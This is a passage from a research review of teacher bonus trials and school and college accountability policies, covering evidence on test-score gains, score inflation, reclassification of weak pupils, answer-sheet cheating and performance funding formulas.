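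A year after the prizes ended, the lead on the formula had almost disappeared. Most of it had come from exam attendance, which fell back once nobody had a reason to encourage it. The lost lead is therefore weak evidence that the learning did not last, though people often cite it as such. The effect on exam marks themselves was still about 0.08, but the estimate was so uncertain that Glewwe and colleagues could not rule out that pupils had kept all of the gain or none of it.

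### Bonuses in Andhra Pradesh

*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports a larger trial in 300 government primary schools chosen to represent rural schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. In 100 of them, each teacher could earn a bonus for her own pupils' progress in mathematics and language. In another 100, all teachers in a school earned the same bonus for the school's average progress. The remaining 100 had no bonus.

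In the first year, the bonus was 500 rupees for each percentage point of improvement in the average score beyond the first five. A teacher whose class improved by 12 points would have earned 3,500 rupees, a little under half of a typical month's salary. The five-point threshold allowed for what pupils forget over the summer, as the opening test came just after the holidays. The second year had no threshold, because both tests came at the same time of year. Bonuses averaged about 3 per cent of annual salary.

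The designers had read the literature on gaming and tried to prevent its usual forms. They based payments on average progress, so teachers had no reason to concentrate on pupils close to a pass mark. In the first year, a pupil who missed the final test counted as having made no progress, and in the second year as having lost five points. No pupil who sat the test could count for less than minus five, so a teacher never gained by keeping a weak child at home. A class whose score fell did not get an easier target the next year. Outside teams gave the tests and marked them centrally. Two cases of cheating still came to light in the second year, and the researchers left them out of the analysis.

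After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. They were also ahead by 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies, for which teachers earned no bonus. In the second year, teachers knew from experience that these two subjects would not be rewarded. Multitask theory predicts that teachers may then take time from science to drill arithmetic, in which case science scores should have suffered. Muralidharan and Sundararaman found that the gains in mathematics and language largely accounted for those in the other subjects, which suggests that children who read better also learned more science.

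Scores in other subjects can show whether schools neglected them. To check more directly whether the mathematics gain was real, the researchers compared types of question within the rewarded tests. Pupils in bonus schools did better on both repeated and new questions, on both multiple-choice and written answers, and on both standard textbook exercises and questions that put the same skill in an unfamiliar form. The gains were similar in size in nearly every comparison. Glewwe and colleagues, who discuss an earlier version of the Indian results, thought that exam technique might have carried over to the unfamiliar questions and the other subjects, since some of the questions were multiple choice. The gains on written answers make this unlikely to be the full explanation.

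Classroom observers saw no difference in how teachers in the two groups worked, and teacher absence was no lower in the bonus schools. In interviews, however, 64 per cent of teachers in the bonus schools said they had prepared pupils specially for the final tests, against 32 per cent in the other schools, and they were about three times as likely to say they had held classes outside school hours. Teachers' own accounts proved unreliable in Kenya, but in this trial the pupils of teachers who reported extra classes and practice tests made more progress.

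### Why test preparation seems to have taught more in India

Teachers in India and Kenya responded to the reward with test preparation, but they did not turn up more often in either country. Lower initial effort cannot easily explain the better results in India. Muralidharan and Sundararaman cite a survey that found a quarter of Indian teachers absent on any given day and fewer than half of all teachers teaching, but Kenyan teachers were also absent from about 27 per cent of their classes.

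Drilling pupils for the Kenyan exams meant drilling them for multiple choice, and there is some evidence that the largest gains came in geography, history and religion, where memory counts most. The Andhra Pradesh tests, by contrast, were written by an Indian testing firm to the researchers' specifications. Between a fifth and just over two-fifths of the questions were multiple choice, and about 30 per cent of the test required pupils to show understanding in an unfamiliar form. Preparing pupils for a test like that is closer to teaching them the subject. Muralidharan and Sundararaman add that exams are so central to Indian schooling that good teaching and exam preparation may already be similar there.

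Kenyan teachers also had an easier way to raise their school's score. Persuading a pupil to sit the exam was worth more to the school than months of better lessons for that pupil could plausibly have been. In India, only 7 to 8 per cent of pupils missed the tests at the end of the first year, so teachers had less to gain from this. Indian teachers also earned something for each additional point, while Kenyan schools had to beat other schools to win a reward. Sharing the reward among colleagues may have mattered too. In India, the individual bonus raised scores by 0.28 standard deviations and the shared one by 0.15, although the schools were so small, mostly with two to five teachers, that colleagues could easily monitor one another.

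The trials in Kenya and India may disagree less than their reputations suggest. Allowing for sampling error, the effect on Kenya's unrewarded exam could lie between about −0.14 and 0.11, and the effect on science in India between 0.03 and 0.20, so the two ranges overlap.

### Copying in Mexican high schools

The trials in Kenya and India paid only teachers. *Aligning Learning Incentives of Students and Teachers* (Behrman, Parker and colleagues, 2012) describes a three-year trial that varied who was paid, in 88 Mexican federal high schools with more than 40,000 students. In 20 schools, students could earn up to 15,000 pesos (about $1,400) a year for their results in a mathematics test. In another 20, mathematics teachers earned 5 per cent of what their students would have earned under that scheme, less a small deduction for some students who fell back. In a third set of 20, both groups could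 earn money, with extra for the results of classmates and colleagues, and other teachers and administrators received a share. The other 28 schools had no incentive payments.

The education ministry sent a monitor to every classroom, and its staff took the test papers away afterwards so that no one could drill next year's students on them. Students copied from one another anyway, and they did so more where students were earning money, especially in the higher grades and the later years. George Wesolowsky, who analysed the answer sheets, looked for pairs of students with the same wrong answers. Two students who know the same material will naturally share many right answers, but they are unlikely to choose the same wrong option again and again. The researchers then lowered the scores of the probable copiers and estimated the effects afresh. For the students who entered in 2008, these were as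 follows, in standard deviations:

| Who could earn money | Grade 10 | Grade 11 | Grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Mathematics teachers | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Students, teachers and administrators | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.57 |

The journal version by Behrman, Parker and Todd (2015), under the same title, ranks the schemes in the same order, with the joint scheme first and no effect from paying teachers alone. FORRT's record of replications has an entry, *Aligning Learning Incentives of Students and Teachers*, that lists one attempt to reproduce an estimate from the original data and code. The attempt produced practically the same figure, which confirms the calculation but does not confirm the adjustment for copying or show that the result holds in other schools.

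Even with the copied answers removed, differences in effort may distort the comparison, because students in the comparison schools had nothing to gain from the test and may not have tried hard. If the student-only scheme's whole advantage came from students trying harder in the exam, the joint scheme would still have raised scores in the third year by between 0.17 and 0.34, depending on the grade. Behrman and colleagues consider this assumption too severe, and it probably is, but it gives a sensible lower bound.

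It is harder to explain why the teachers' bonuses had no effect. The sums were not trivial. In the researchers' example, a full-time teacher would earn 10 to 15 per cent of a year's salary, several times the average bonus in India. Perhaps teenagers decide for themselves how hard to work at calculus, and a teacher can do little to change that unless the students also want the result.

The designers knew that the payment rules had a loophole. A student who expected to reach the second-lowest of four levels in both grade 10 and grade 11 would earn 2,500 pesos in total. By deliberately scoring in the lowest level in grade 10 and then rising to the second-lowest in grade 11, the same student would earn 4,000. The designers left the loophole in because they wanted to pay nothing for a lack of progress in grade 11, and they thought students were too unsure of their future scores to exploit it.

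### A trial without an effect in Nashville

Behrman and colleagues, like Muralidharan and Sundararaman, cite a disappointing American trial by Matthew Springer and colleagues. In Nashville, Tennessee, middle-school mathematics teachers who had volunteered could earn $5,000, $10,000 or $15,000 depending on their students' test scores. According to Behrman and colleagues, the effect over three years in grades 6 to 8 was at most 0.06 standard deviations and could easily have been due to chance. In grade 5, however, the effects were 0.18 and 0.20 in the second and third years. An effect in one grade out of four is weak evidence, but it makes "no effect" a slight simplification. Muralidharan and Sundararaman mention a second trial, in New York, that also found no effect on learning.

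These results count against the hope that American teachers are holding back effort that a bonus would release. We can learn much less from them about gaming, because if the bonus hardly changed the scores it depended on, teachers can have done little coaching or cheating in response, or at least little that worked.

### Pay for percentile

In *Pay for Percentile* (2012), Gadi Barlevy and Derek Neal proposed a teacher bonus that does not need the same kind of test every year. Each pupil competes with pupils in other schools who started the year at the same level. A pupil who finishes ahead of 60 per cent of that group scores 60, and the teacher's bonus depends on the class average. Even the weakest pupils can raise the bonus, because they compete only with pupils who started at a similar level.

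Pay for percentile uses only the order in which pupils finish, so this year's test need not be on the same scale as last year's. Under ordinary schemes, test-writers tend to reuse questions and formats to keep scores comparable, and teachers can learn to coach pupils for them. Under pay for percentile, the writers can change both every year, though teachers can still cheat or neglect a subject that the test never covers. Teachers also compete for pay without being able to tell during the year how well they are doing. Behrman and colleagues note that Barlevy and Neal's model leaves out students' own effort, which mattered a great deal in Mexico.

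Few trials have directly compared bonus formulas, according to *Pay by Design*, a study by Prashant Loyalka and colleagues that did so in 216 schools in western China. Teachers under pay for percentile got better results than teachers whose bonus depended on the class's average score or average gain, and pupils at all levels benefited. *Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs* (2023), by Isaac Mbiti, Mauricio Romero and Youdi Schipper, reported results less favourable to pay for percentile in Tanzania. A simpler scheme that paid for each skill a pupil mastered worked at least as well for the same money, possibly because teachers could see what would earn them a bonus.

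Daniel Gilligan and colleagues tested pay for percentile with grade 6 mathematics teachers in rural Uganda, where schools often push weak pupils out before the leaving exam. *Educator Incentives and Educational Triage in Rural Primary Schools* (2022) reports no overall gain in mathematics, but attendance two school years later rose from 56 to 60 per cent. The scheme therefore seems to have reduced the pushing out of weak pupils, a form of reclassification, without improving teaching in general. In schools that had mathematics books, pupils did improve on the material the books covered.

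*Recruitment, Effort, and Retention Effects of Performance Contracts for Civil Servants* (Clare Leaver and colleagues, 2021) reports a Rwandan trial that combined pay for percentile, based on pupils' results, with rewards for teachers' presence at school, lesson preparation and conduct of lessons. By the second year, the contract had raised pupils' learning by 0.16 standard deviations through the effort of teachers already in post, and by 0.20 once the researchers included its effect on who applied for the job. Teachers were also present more often, unlike in Kenya and India. This would be expected if people respond to whatever the formula counts, but the trial cannot show how much of the gain in learning came from paying for presence, because no group of teachers had a bonus based on scores alone.

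### Surrogation in the laboratory

A teacher who coaches for a bonus may know that she is not teaching much, or she may come to believe that the score and the learning are the same thing. Accounting researchers call the second response surrogation, and in a principal or an agent it amounts to redefinition by substitution. A teacher who knows the difference loses her reason to coach when the bonus ends, but one who equates the score with learning may not.

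In *Lost in Translation* (2012), Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler tested whether pay encourages surrogation, the tendency to treat a measure as though it were the strategy itself. Participants acted as managers in a firm with a stated strategy and measures of its progress, and the researchers varied how pay depended on those measures. Participants paid on a single measure were more inclined to treat it as the strategy. Paying them on several measures of the same strategy reduced this tendency, presumably because several measures are harder to mistake for a single aim.

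*Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013) found less surrogation among participants who had helped to choose the strategy. Jeremiah Bentley's *Decreasing Operational Distortion and Surrogation through Narrative Reporting* (2019) found that letting people explain their results in words alongside the figures also helped.

An experiment of this kind can separate belief from self-interest better than a school trial can, but the setting is artificial. The participants had only just learned of the strategy and had no stake in it outside the experiment, so they may have easily let a number replace it in their thinking. Most teachers have spent years thinking about what learning is before anyone offers them a bonus. But they may then work under the measure for years, and a laboratory session is too short to show the effects of that.

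### Time, stakes and fixed rules

The school trials ran for two or three years, and responses were still changing when they stopped. In Kenya, some teachers did not realise until the first prize-giving that they had lost marks for absent pupils, and exam scores rose more in the second year. Copying in Mexico grew as the programme went on. Muralidharan and Sundararaman expect that teachers would become more sophisticated about the formula if it became permanent policy. But a short trial can also understate a reward's benefits, since teachers who expect the bonus to end have little reason to invest in skills that take years to show. Only the Rwandan programme was designed to test who would enter teaching under such a contract, and the others could not show much about this.

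Most of the rewards were modest, and nobody lost a job and no school closed because of the results. Larger rewards might lead to more teaching or more cheating, and Muralidharan and Sundararaman say they do not know the best ratio of bonus to salary.

A trial also needs a stable measure, so the researchers generally fixed the rules in advance and kept them. Those who set incentives outside trials can change the rules, and the Mexican trial suggests how they might do so. When the organisers applied the usual method of setting cut scores to the first year's results, over 90 per cent of students in grades 11 and 12 fell into the lowest level and hardly anyone in any grade reached the top two. Few would have been paid, and the organisers feared that students and teachers would give up, so they chose easier cut scores that matched the spread of results on an existing national test.

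## School records before and after accountability laws

American accountability laws were harsher and lasted longer than the bonus schemes in the trials. They are also harder to study, because they applied to every public school in a state or city and so left no randomly chosen comparison group. Researchers instead search existing school records for an abrupt change when the law took effect, or for differences between schools under more and less pressure.

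### The No Child Left Behind Act

The best known of these laws is the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, which President George W. Bush signed in January 2002. It required states to test pupils in reading and mathematics every year from grade 3 to grade 8, and once in high school. Each state chose its own tests and set its own cut score for proficiency, which every pupil was supposed to reach by 2014. Until then, schools had to meet yearly targets, overall and for groups such as poor pupils and pupils with disabilities. If a school kept missing them, its district had to offer pupils transfers and extra help such as private tutoring, and could eventually close the school or replace its staff.

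No state reached full proficiency. From 2012 the federal government released most states from parts of the Act, and in December 2015 the Every Student Succeeds Act replaced it. The new law, which still applies, keeps the annual tests but lets states set their own goals and largely decide what to do about schools that miss them. States must still identify their weakest schools. They must also judge schools on at least one measure besides tests and graduation, and many use attendance.

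Forty-four states already had some form of test-based accountability when the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 came in, according to Education Next's *What To Do About NCLB*. Much of the best evidence on how schools respond to such systems comes from Texas and Chicago in the 1990s.

### Score inflation in an unnamed district

In the late 1980s John Cannell reported that almost all American states and most school districts described their pupils as above the national average. People called this the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children are above average. The explanation was partly innocent, since publishers had set the national averages years earlier. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, suspected that schools were also teaching to the particular test they used.

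They found a large, poor urban district that had used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986 and a different one from 1987. In 1990 they went back and gave the old test to 840 third-grade pupils in 36 schools. Teachers no longer had any reason to prepare pupils for it, so it served as an audit measure. Scores are in grade equivalents, where 3.7 is the national average for a third-grader in spring and 0.1 is about a month of schooling. The score of the median school moved as follows:

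| Subject | Old test, 1986 | New test, 1987 | New test, 1990 | Old test again, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

The district's published mathematics scores dropped when the test changed and then recovered fully, but scores on the old test had fallen by about four months. Converting the 1990 results on the old test to more recent national averages, to match those of the new test, widens the gap between the two tests to about six months. Pupils who took both tests in 1990 typically scored at the 67th percentile in mathematics on the new test and 16 points lower on the old one.

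Low effort on a test that did not count probably doesn't explain the drop. Koretz and colleagues gave another sample of pupils a parallel version of the district's current test, also without consequences, and scores differed from the official ones by no more than a month of schooling, although practice on the official version a few weeks earlier may have helped a little. A change in intake doesn't explain the drop either, because the share of minority pupils had hardly changed on average.

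The researchers also wrote their own test, which covered the same content as the district's but used open-ended questions and questions with several right answers. Pupils everywhere might find such questions harder, so the researchers first used results from two other districts to put the tests on a common scale. The district's pupils still scored seven months lower in mathematics and three months lower in reading than they had on the district's test.

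The evidence of score inflation is weaker in reading. Scores on the new test never recovered, and in 1990 the median school did about equally well on both tests when its old-test scores were measured against newer averages. The four-month fall on the old test could mean that the 1986 scores were inflated or that pupils had become worse readers.

*Source of Lake Wobegon*, an essay by Richard Phelps, objects that the evidence for score inflation is thin and depends partly on this one experiment, in an unidentified district with unidentified tests. The complaint is reasonable because nobody else can check the results. Koretz and colleagues had promised anonymity because districts saw taking part as politically risky, and one withdrew only weeks before testing. The complaint doesn't apply to the later studies of Texas and Chicago, which used public or administrative records from named places.

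### Texas against the national test

Texas introduced the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) in 1990 and used it fully from 1994. Pupils had to pass it to graduate from high school, and the results affected teachers' and principals' evaluations. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a Texas miracle. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the state's TAAS results with its results on NAEP, the national test without stakes.

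Between 1994 and 1998, the reading scores of white fourth-graders in Texas rose by 0.31 standard deviations on the state test, TAAS, but by 0.13 on the national test, NAEP. Pupils of colour gained more on TAAS, up to 0.49, and 0.15 on NAEP. By this comparison, between a third and two-fifths of the TAAS gain also appeared on NAEP. NAEP scores rose by about as much in the rest of the country, so little of even this share looks like an effect of Texan policy. In fourth-grade mathematics, by contrast, Texan NAEP scores rose by between 0.25 and 0.43 from 1992 to 1996, well above the national gain, though TAAS scores rose by much more.

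The two tests also gave different results for the gap between white and black pupils. On NAEP, the gap in fourth-grade reading was one standard deviation in 1998 and had widened slightly. On TAAS, the gap was about half as large and shrinking. Some pupils had reached the top of the TAAS scale, which narrows the gap artificially because the strongest pupils cannot score any higher. But a low ceiling also holds down average gains, so it cannot explain why TAAS scores rose more than NAEP scores.

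NAEP is an imperfect check. It covers content that a national panel agreed on, while TAAS followed the Texas curriculum, and Klein and colleagues did not compare the two in detail. Some of the gap may therefore be learning that NAEP missed. That probably does not explain most of the gap in fourth-grade reading, because the subject can hardly differ so much between Texas and other states. The comparison may also be biased in Texas's favor. Texas was excluding more pupils with disabilities from NAEP while the country as a whole was excluding fewer, and more Texan pupils were repeating years or dropping out. These changes raise the average score of the pupils who remain.

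In a smaller study in the same report, about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texan schools took TAAS and, a few weeks later, three other tests. Individual pupils who did well on TAAS tended to do well on the others. Among school averages, however, the correlation between TAAS mathematics and another mathematics test was 0.02, while the three other tests correlated with one another at between 0.71 and 0.88. School averages normally correlate more strongly than individual scores do, because errors cancel out. This result could happen if schools differed widely in how much they coached for the state test. Klein and colleagues drew few conclusions because they had studied only 20 schools and had not chosen them to represent the state.

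Another team at the same institute, RAND, had praised Texas a few months earlier, and Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* contrasted the two reports. They conflict less than the headlines did, because they addressed different questions. David Grissmer and colleagues found that Texan pupils did better on NAEP than similar pupils elsewhere, while Klein and colleagues examined whether the gains on the state's own test were believable. Texas's schools could be good even if scores on that test were inflated.

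### What Chicago's pupils had learned

Comparing two tests shows how much of a gain failed to carry over, but not what produced the rest. Chicago's records give more detail. From 1996 the city put schools on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and could then dismiss or move the staff. Pupils in grades 3, 6 and 8 had to reach a minimum score in reading and mathematics before moving up. Those who failed went to summer school and retook the tests. In 1997 roughly a fifth of third-graders had to repeat the year.

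Jacob's *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2002 working paper, published in a journal in 2005) used these records to follow individual pupils. He used results from 1993 to 1996 to predict what later pupils would have scored without the policy, given their backgrounds and earlier marks. By 2000, actual scores were about 0.3 standard deviations above the prediction in mathematics and 0.2 in reading. Scores stayed fairly flat in other large Midwestern cities, which had no comparable policy.

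Chicago's pupils also sat a state test that did not count towards promotion or probation. Their scores on it had been rising before the policy and kept rising, but Jacob found no general jump in 1997. Once he allowed for earlier trends, the policy's effect relative to other Illinois cities was slightly negative. But the state test was an imperfect check on learning, because newspapers had compared schools on it every year and the state began using it in 1995 to put weak schools on a watch list. Schools may have coached for it until 1996 and then switched to the city's test. If so, the loss of coaching would have hidden some real learning.

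Jacob looked at individual questions. In mathematics, the share of pupils answering correctly rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic skills such as computation, and by 1.7 points on harder skills such as estimation and word problems. Computation with fractions improved most, by 5.7 points, while some kinds of estimation did not improve at all. Basic skills made up a large part of the city's test and a smaller part of the state's. These results seem to fit the multitask theory, though pupils did learn useful skills such as adding fractions.

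In reading, pupils improved about equally on all types of question, but nearly twice as much on the last fifth of the test as on the first (6.7 points against 3.6). Jacob attributes this to pupils concentrating for longer. Guessing at questions they would once have left blank could account for at most 10 to 15 per cent of the overall gains. Schools also helped by changing the meals they served during testing, a finding Jacob cites from David Figlio and Joshua Winicki. Gains from greater effort are an unusual kind of score inflation, because pupils know no more than before but their earlier scores had understated what they knew.

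Gains in mathematics and reading were two to four times as large as those in science and social studies, which did not count toward accountability. Science and social studies scores still rose, so schools had not simply sacrificed those subjects.

The policy may have been good value even if only part of the gain in scores was real learning. Jacob estimated its full cost, including summer school and repeated years, at about $447 per pupil a year. In a randomised trial in Tennessee, cutting classes from 22 pupils to 15 raised scores by about 0.2 standard deviations, at an estimated cost of $3,501. If only a third of a 0.25 gain in Chicago was real, that would be about 0.08 standard deviations, or roughly three times as much per dollar as small classes achieved. If none of it was real, which the state test results do not rule out, the policy was poor value.

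### Pupils near the cut score

When a school's rating depends on how many pupils pass, a change in a pupil's score affects the rating only if it crosses the passing score. If the passing score is 200, raising one pupil from 198 to 201 adds one to the count, while raising another from 120 to 190 adds nothing. Schools therefore have an incentive to concentrate on pupils near the passing score, which Bellwether (2020), an education consultancy, lists among the unintended consequences of these systems.

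In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) compared Chicago pupils' scores before and after two accountability reforms, the city's own in 1996 and the federal one in 2002. They grouped pupils by earlier achievement. After both reforms, reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range, but not among the weakest.

That pattern alone could also arise if schools taught everyone more demanding material, which the weakest pupils could not follow. But the required standard differed between grades and years, and Neal and Schanzenbach found signs that the gains shifted towards pupils near the current standard. This shift is easier to explain if teachers had the standard in mind, but it does not show whether they tutored selected pupils or pitched whole lessons at that level.

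Jacob found a milder version of this pattern in the same city, where pupils between the 10th and 50th percentiles gained more than classmates below or above them. But the difference between schools was larger. In sixth-grade mathematics, pupils in the weakest schools gained 0.16 standard deviations more than similar pupils in the strongest schools, which faced no real risk of probation. He concluded that schools mostly responded as a whole rather than singling out particular pupils.

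When a school focuses on pupils near the passing mark, the pupils it has given up on lose out, as do strong pupils who would pass anyway. In principle, the federal requirement that all pupils pass by 2014 protected the weakest. But a school that might face sanctions this year has little reason to start with the pupils furthest from passing.

### Reclassification

A school can also raise its pass rate by removing weak pupils from the count. In Chicago, pupils in some special education programmes did not take the test, and the city left out the scores of others. Jacob estimates that by 1998 the city's accountability policy had raised the share of pupils in special education by 1 to 3 percentage points, an increase of 14 to 24 per cent. The increase was concentrated in the weakest schools, which were most at risk under the policy. Among sixth-graders with low earlier scores, special education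 placements rose by 50 per cent in those schools, by about 32 per cent in middling ones and not at all in the strongest.

Some of those pupils may have needed special education all along. Before the policy, the strongest schools were more likely to place pupils with such scores in special education, so the weakest schools were partly catching up. But that does not easily explain why they started in the year when these placements began to protect their ratings.

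Two studies of other states found similar results. David Figlio and Lawrence Getzler followed pupils in several Florida counties before and after the state introduced a new test, and found that schools became more likely to classify poor and low-scoring pupils as disabled. Julie Cullen and Randall Reback compared Texas schools by how much exempting pupils could improve their ratings, and found more exemptions where the possible improvement was larger. A general rise in diagnoses, from better screening for instance, would not explain the Texas pattern, because it would not depend on the rating formula.

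Schools can also keep pupils back a year. A child who repeats grade 2 is a year older when taking the grade 3 test. In 1997, more pupils repeated grades that had no promotion test than in the years before the policy. The repetition rate rose by a third in grade 1 and doubled in grade 2. In grades 4, 5 and 7, it rose from only about 1 per cent to between two and a half and three times that rate.

In *Testing, Crime and Punishment* (2006), Figlio examined suspension, a more temporary way to remove pupils. He used 41,803 incidents in Florida in which two pupils were suspended and both had earlier test scores on record, and compared the pupils within each pair to hold the seriousness of the incident roughly constant. Schools gave the lower-scoring pupil a longer suspension throughout the year, but the difference grew considerably around the time of the tests, and only in grades that took them.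 The lower-scoring pupil may have behaved worse, but it would be strange if this happened particularly around test time and only in the tested grades.

To close these loopholes, the No Child Left Behind Act required schools to test at least 95 per cent of pupils, both overall and in each group, including pupils with disabilities. This made it harder to keep pupils out of the tests by placing them in special education, though a school could still make a pupil repeat a year.

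### Altered answer sheets

In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for teachers who changed their pupils' answers. They had Chicago pupils' answers to each Iowa Test question in grades 3 to 7 but no confessions, so they relied on two signs that cheating should leave.

The first sign of cheating is a large jump in a class's scores followed by poor results the next year. If a teacher corrects her pupils' wrong answers on the test in May, their scores rise sharply even though they know no more than before. Under an honest teacher the next year, they appear to make little progress or even go backwards. The effects of good teaching also fade, but usually less abruptly. Jacob and Levitt ranked every class by how far its scores jumped and how poorly the same pupils did the year after.

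The second sign of cheating is in the pupils' answers. A teacher in a hurry may fill in the same block of answers on many sheets, so the researchers looked for improbable runs of consecutive questions that pupils in a class had answered identically. They also measured how similar the answers in a class were overall, and whether the similarity was concentrated on certain questions. Finally, they compared each pupil's answers with those of others who had the same total score, because a pupil who gets the hard questions right and the easy ones wrong may have had help.

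Either trace can appear without cheating. A class that has just studied a topic will give similar answers to questions on it, and scores can jump by luck. But in honest classes, the two should rarely occur together. Suppose that 5 per cent of 1,000 classes have a suspicious jump and 5 per cent have suspicious answers. If the two were unrelated, two or three classes would have both. If 43 have both, then about 40 classes, or 4 per cent, have probably cheated. The actual method was more elaborate, but the reasoning is the same.

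Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year, and that it responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* describes both this study and a later test of their method for detecting cheating, in which the city retested selected classes under close supervision. Scores fell sharply in the classes the method had flagged, while classes that had made large gains with ordinary answer patterns largely kept them.

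The retest supports the accusations, but it cannot show how many cheats the method missed. A teacher who changed a few scattered answers, allowed extra time or hinted at the right answer would leave hardly any trace, so the estimate of 4 to 5 per cent is a lower bound. Even so, Jacob and Levitt thought cheating accounted for an extremely small part of the city's overall gains. The pattern of gains across questions supports this, since a teacher altering answer sheets has no obvious reason to correct answers on fractions but not on estimation.

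### Too many scores at the pass mark

In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (2019), Thomas Dee, Will Dobbie, Brian Jacob and Jonah Rockoff found manipulation in New York from the distribution of scores alone. High-school students there take the Regents examinations, and for years teachers marked their own school's papers. The main pass mark was 65.

With honest marking, the number of students at each score should change smoothly from one score to the next. In New York, far fewer students than expected scored just below the pass mark of 65 and far more scored 65 or just above, a pattern researchers call bunching. To measure it, Dee and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the scores further from the pass mark and used the curve to estimate how many students would have received each score near it. From the shortage below the pass mark and the excess above it, they estimated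 that teachers had raised about 40 per cent of the scores just below the pass mark.

A spike could also appear because converting raw marks into final scores makes some scores more common than others. But in New York, the bunching disappeared after the state stopped schools from re-marking papers that had narrowly failed, starting in 2011, and the city then moved marking away from students' own schools. This suggests that the bunching came from how schools marked the papers, not from the score conversion. Like the Chicago method, looking for spikes misses some manipulation, such as generous marking of every paper, which shifts the whole distribution and leaves no spike.

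Teachers probably raised scores mostly to spare their students the consequences of failing, not because of accountability pressure. Dee and colleagues reached this conclusion after finding bunching before the federal law took effect and in schools that had little to gain from it. A raised score increased a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of taking advanced courses by about 10 points, perhaps because stronger students who would otherwise have repeated the course never learned the basics properly.

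### Evidence that accountability raised learning

In *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (2011), Dee and Jacob found real gains from the federal law. They expected it to change little in states that already attached consequences to schools' results and much more in states that did not, so they compared how far each group's NAEP scores departed from its own earlier trend. By 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Eighth-grade mathematics improved somewhat, especially among groups that usually score low, but fourth-grade reading did not improve. NAEP had no stakes for schools, so coaching for state tests is unlikely to explain much of the gains.

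The comparison between states is the weak point, because it could bias the estimate in either direction. Before the law, 44 states had some kind of test-based accountability, so few went from nothing to the full federal system, and even states with strict systems had to change some of their rules. Both facts would make the law's effect look smaller than it was. But states that had not adopted accountability by 2002 may have differed in other ways, and if they were improving their mathematics teaching for other reasons, the estimate is too high.

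The result is broadly consistent with the evidence from Texas, where fourth-grade mathematics was also the one comparison in which the state clearly outpaced the country on NAEP. Yet the unnamed district's clearest score inflation was in mathematics too. Children learn most of their mathematics at school, whereas families have more influence on how well they read, so schools under pressure can probably do more to raise mathematics scores than reading scores, both by teaching the subject and by coaching students for the test.

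In the 2024 round of NAEP, published in 2025, a third of eighth-graders scored below the basic level in reading, the largest share ever recorded. Weaker pupils' scores had begun to slip around 2013, well before the pandemic and soon after the federal government began to relax the No Child Left Behind Act. Some researchers suspect that the reduced pressure on schools is partly to blame. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but smartphones were also spreading among teenagers in those years. The causes are hard to separate because a change that affects the whole country at once leaves few unaffected pupils for comparison.

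Test scores, even on NAEP, are a proxy for what students can do later. *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (2016), by David Deming, Sarah Cohodes, Jennifer Jennings and Christopher Jencks, followed Texan high-school students of the 1990s into adulthood. Texas rated schools partly by pass rates and kept raising the required rate, so a school could be safe from a low rating one year and at risk of one a few years later. The researchers could therefore compare students who attended the same school when it was under more or less pressure.

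When a school risked the lowest rating, its students did better on the state test. They were later more likely to attend college and complete a four-year degree, and they earned more at 25. Coaching for a tenth-grade test is unlikely to explain those later gains. When a school was close to a higher rating, its students gained nothing on average. Such schools classified more of their weak pupils as needing special education, which kept those pupils' scores from counting toward the rating. Low-scoring students at these schools were later less likely to finish college, and they earned less.

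Arithmetic may account for part of the difference. A school where 76 of 100 pupils pass can reach a pass rate of 80 per cent by removing five who fail. A school where 40 pass and the target is 44 per cent is also four points short, but it has to remove ten. The better school therefore needs to reclassify fewer pupils, and its few weak pupils are easier to overlook. The records follow all low-scoring students at such schools, including those who stayed in ordinary classes, so they do not show whether the special education label harmed these pupils or whether the school had stopped trying to teach them.

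## Comparisons of colleges with and without performance funding

American public colleges have more ways to improve their figures than the schools in Texas or Chicago had. Many choose whom to admit, and colleges decide which qualifications to offer and award them themselves. States used to fund colleges largely by enrollment, which gave them little direct financial reason to help students finish. Under *performance funding*, a state bases part of a college's public funding on measured results, most often the number of students who complete a qualification.

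### How a completion becomes money

Suppose a state divides $2 million among five community colleges in proportion to the number of qualifications each awards. Each college awards 300 associate's degrees, which take two years, and 100 short certificates, which take half a year. Together they award 2,000 qualifications, so the state pays $1,000 for each one and every college gets $400,000.

One college then switches 50 degree places to certificates. It can teach four half-year certificates in the time one degree takes, so it now awards 250 degrees and 300 certificates. With 550 of the state's 2,150 completions, it gets about $512,000, and the other four get about $372,000 each. If the other four do the same, each college gets $400,000 again, and the state awards 250 fewer degrees than it did originally.

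According to Li and Kennedy (2018), in *Performance Funding Policy Effects on Community College Outcomes*, all but three state formulas paid as much for a certificate as for an associate's degree. A college can also earn more without moving students from degree programs into certificate programs. If the first few courses of a degree meet the requirements for a short certificate, the college can award the certificate along the way, and a student who then finishes the degree counts twice.

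Real formulas usually include other measures, such as credits earned or transfers to a university. In *New Evidence on the Evolution and Landscape of Performance Funding*, Rosinger, Ortagus and colleagues (2021) found that 28 of the 32 states with funded formulas in fiscal 2020 counted qualifications awarded, while only eight counted graduates' jobs or earnings.

### The spread of the policy and the money at stake

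Tennessee started the first performance funding scheme in 1979. Five states had funded formulas in 1997, ten in 2010 and 32 in 2020. Missouri also had a formula in 2020 but put no money into it. Since 1997, 41 states have had a policy at some time, and several have dropped theirs and later brought it back.
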